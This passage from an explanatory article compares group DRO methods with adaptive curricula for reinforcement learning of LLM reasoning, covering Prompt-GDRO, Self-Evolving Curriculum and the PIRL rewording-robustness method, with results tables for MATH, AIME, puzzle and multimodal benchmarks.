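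These averages also do not show whether accuracy improved in the worst group, which is the aim of group DRO. The only worst-group results come from a small test of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH benchmark. Single-try accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a more standard version of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The weights in that test were spread over about 24 groups, so the groups were not the ten difficulty bins of the main experiments.

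### Group DRO or a curriculum?

A curriculum selects problems for each stage of training so that the model learns as much as possible. Group DRO instead aims to improve performance on the group where it is lowest. Panaganti and colleagues describe the behaviour of their methods as an emergent curriculum, and in the lay summary of the ICML 2026 version, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven RL for LLM Reasoning*, they stress that training follows the model's "reasoning frontier".

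Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, set out to build a curriculum directly. They divide the training problems into fixed categories, such as difficulty levels, and keep a running estimate of how useful each category is. Categories with higher estimates supply more problems. The measure of usefulness is the average size of the advantages, ignoring their sign. With right-or-wrong scoring and many rollouts, this is

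2√(p(1 − p)).

The table compares it with the error rate, which a worst-case rule would use.

| Success rate | Error rate | Average size of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case rule gives priority to problems that the model never solves, whereas the curriculum gives them none. If Rollout-GDRO measures noise by the variance of the reward, its square-root rule allocates rollouts in proportion to the same function that the curriculum uses. The two methods then favour the same problems, although the curriculum changes how often they appear and Rollout-GDRO changes how many answers the model writes for each.

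The size of the advantages can also show whether the model can learn from a category, which the average reward does not show. If the model always solves half the problems in a category and never solves the rest, the average success rate is 50%, but every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that category.

Chen, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. For each kind of puzzle, they trained on the three easiest levels and tested on a harder one. For mathematics, they trained on the MATH dataset and tested on several benchmarks, including the AIME 2024 competition. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained on problems in random order and of models trained with their curriculum.

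| Test | 3B, random | 3B, curriculum | 7B, random | 7B, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 |
| Zebra puzzles | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC | 31.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 17.5 |

The smaller model improved on all four tests, but the larger one did slightly worse on two. The smaller model's gain on the competition, which has only 30 problems, amounts to less than one problem. Ordering problems from easy to hard in a fixed sequence did worse than the adaptive curriculum in seven of the eight comparisons, which supports adjusting the choice of problems to the model's progress.

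They also trained the smaller model on all three kinds of puzzle at once, with nine categories that combined puzzle type and difficulty. On the harder test levels, the lowest accuracy among the three puzzles rose from 25.1% to 31.2%. A curriculum can therefore raise the worst result even if it isn't designed to, at least when the model can learn the tasks it does worst on.

Other curricula differ mainly in how they measure usefulness. *DUMP* (2025) also uses the size of the advantages but adds a bonus for categories it has rarely sampled, in case their estimates are out of date. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) groups questions by the number of reasoning steps and favours the groups where training most improves validation accuracy. This measures learning more directly but requires regular tests on held-out problems.

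Prompt-GDRO is better understood as a curriculum built with group DRO's methods than as group DRO itself. It uses the exponential weights of group DRO, but its groups change during training, its weights favour partly solved problems, and its main results are averages. Its practical advantage over Chen, Lu and colleagues' method is that it finds the difficulty groups automatically. No direct comparison shows which of the two methods trains a better model.

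### Groups made by rewording a problem

A worst-case objective makes more sense when the groups are different versions of the same problem. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, study models that answer questions about images. They found that reinforcement learning can make such models worse at handling new wordings. Their ideal objective is to maximise, on average over problems,

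the lowest expected reward over all rewordings that keep the same answer.

Each rewording of a problem acts as a group. Because the versions share one correct answer, a difference in reward between them is much more likely to come from a weakness in the model than from a difference in the problems. An unsolvable problem also cannot take weight from other problems, since the worst case is chosen only among versions of the same problem. Unlike reweighting, rewording can also create examples that the training data lack.

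The set of possible rewordings is too large to search, so the method, PIRL, approximates them by making small changes to the instruction's numerical representation, in whatever direction lowers the reward, while keeping the image and question fixed. These changes need not correspond to any real wording. PIRL then penalises the model if the change alters its token probabilities. It also trains on five instruction templates and uses a reward that distinguishes wrong answers from answers in the wrong format.

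Tang and colleagues tested two models on seven benchmarks, first with the training template and then with randomly chosen templates. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| GRPO with five templates | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| PIRL | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Much of the improvement for the first model came from training on several templates. In a further test on exam questions, the average change was 0.0 points without the adversarial changes and +0.6 with them. Tang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive, so they do not claim that the adversary is necessary. The tests measure average accuracy over randomly chosen templates, not accuracy on the worst one, so they do not show whether PIRL improves the worst case that motivated it.
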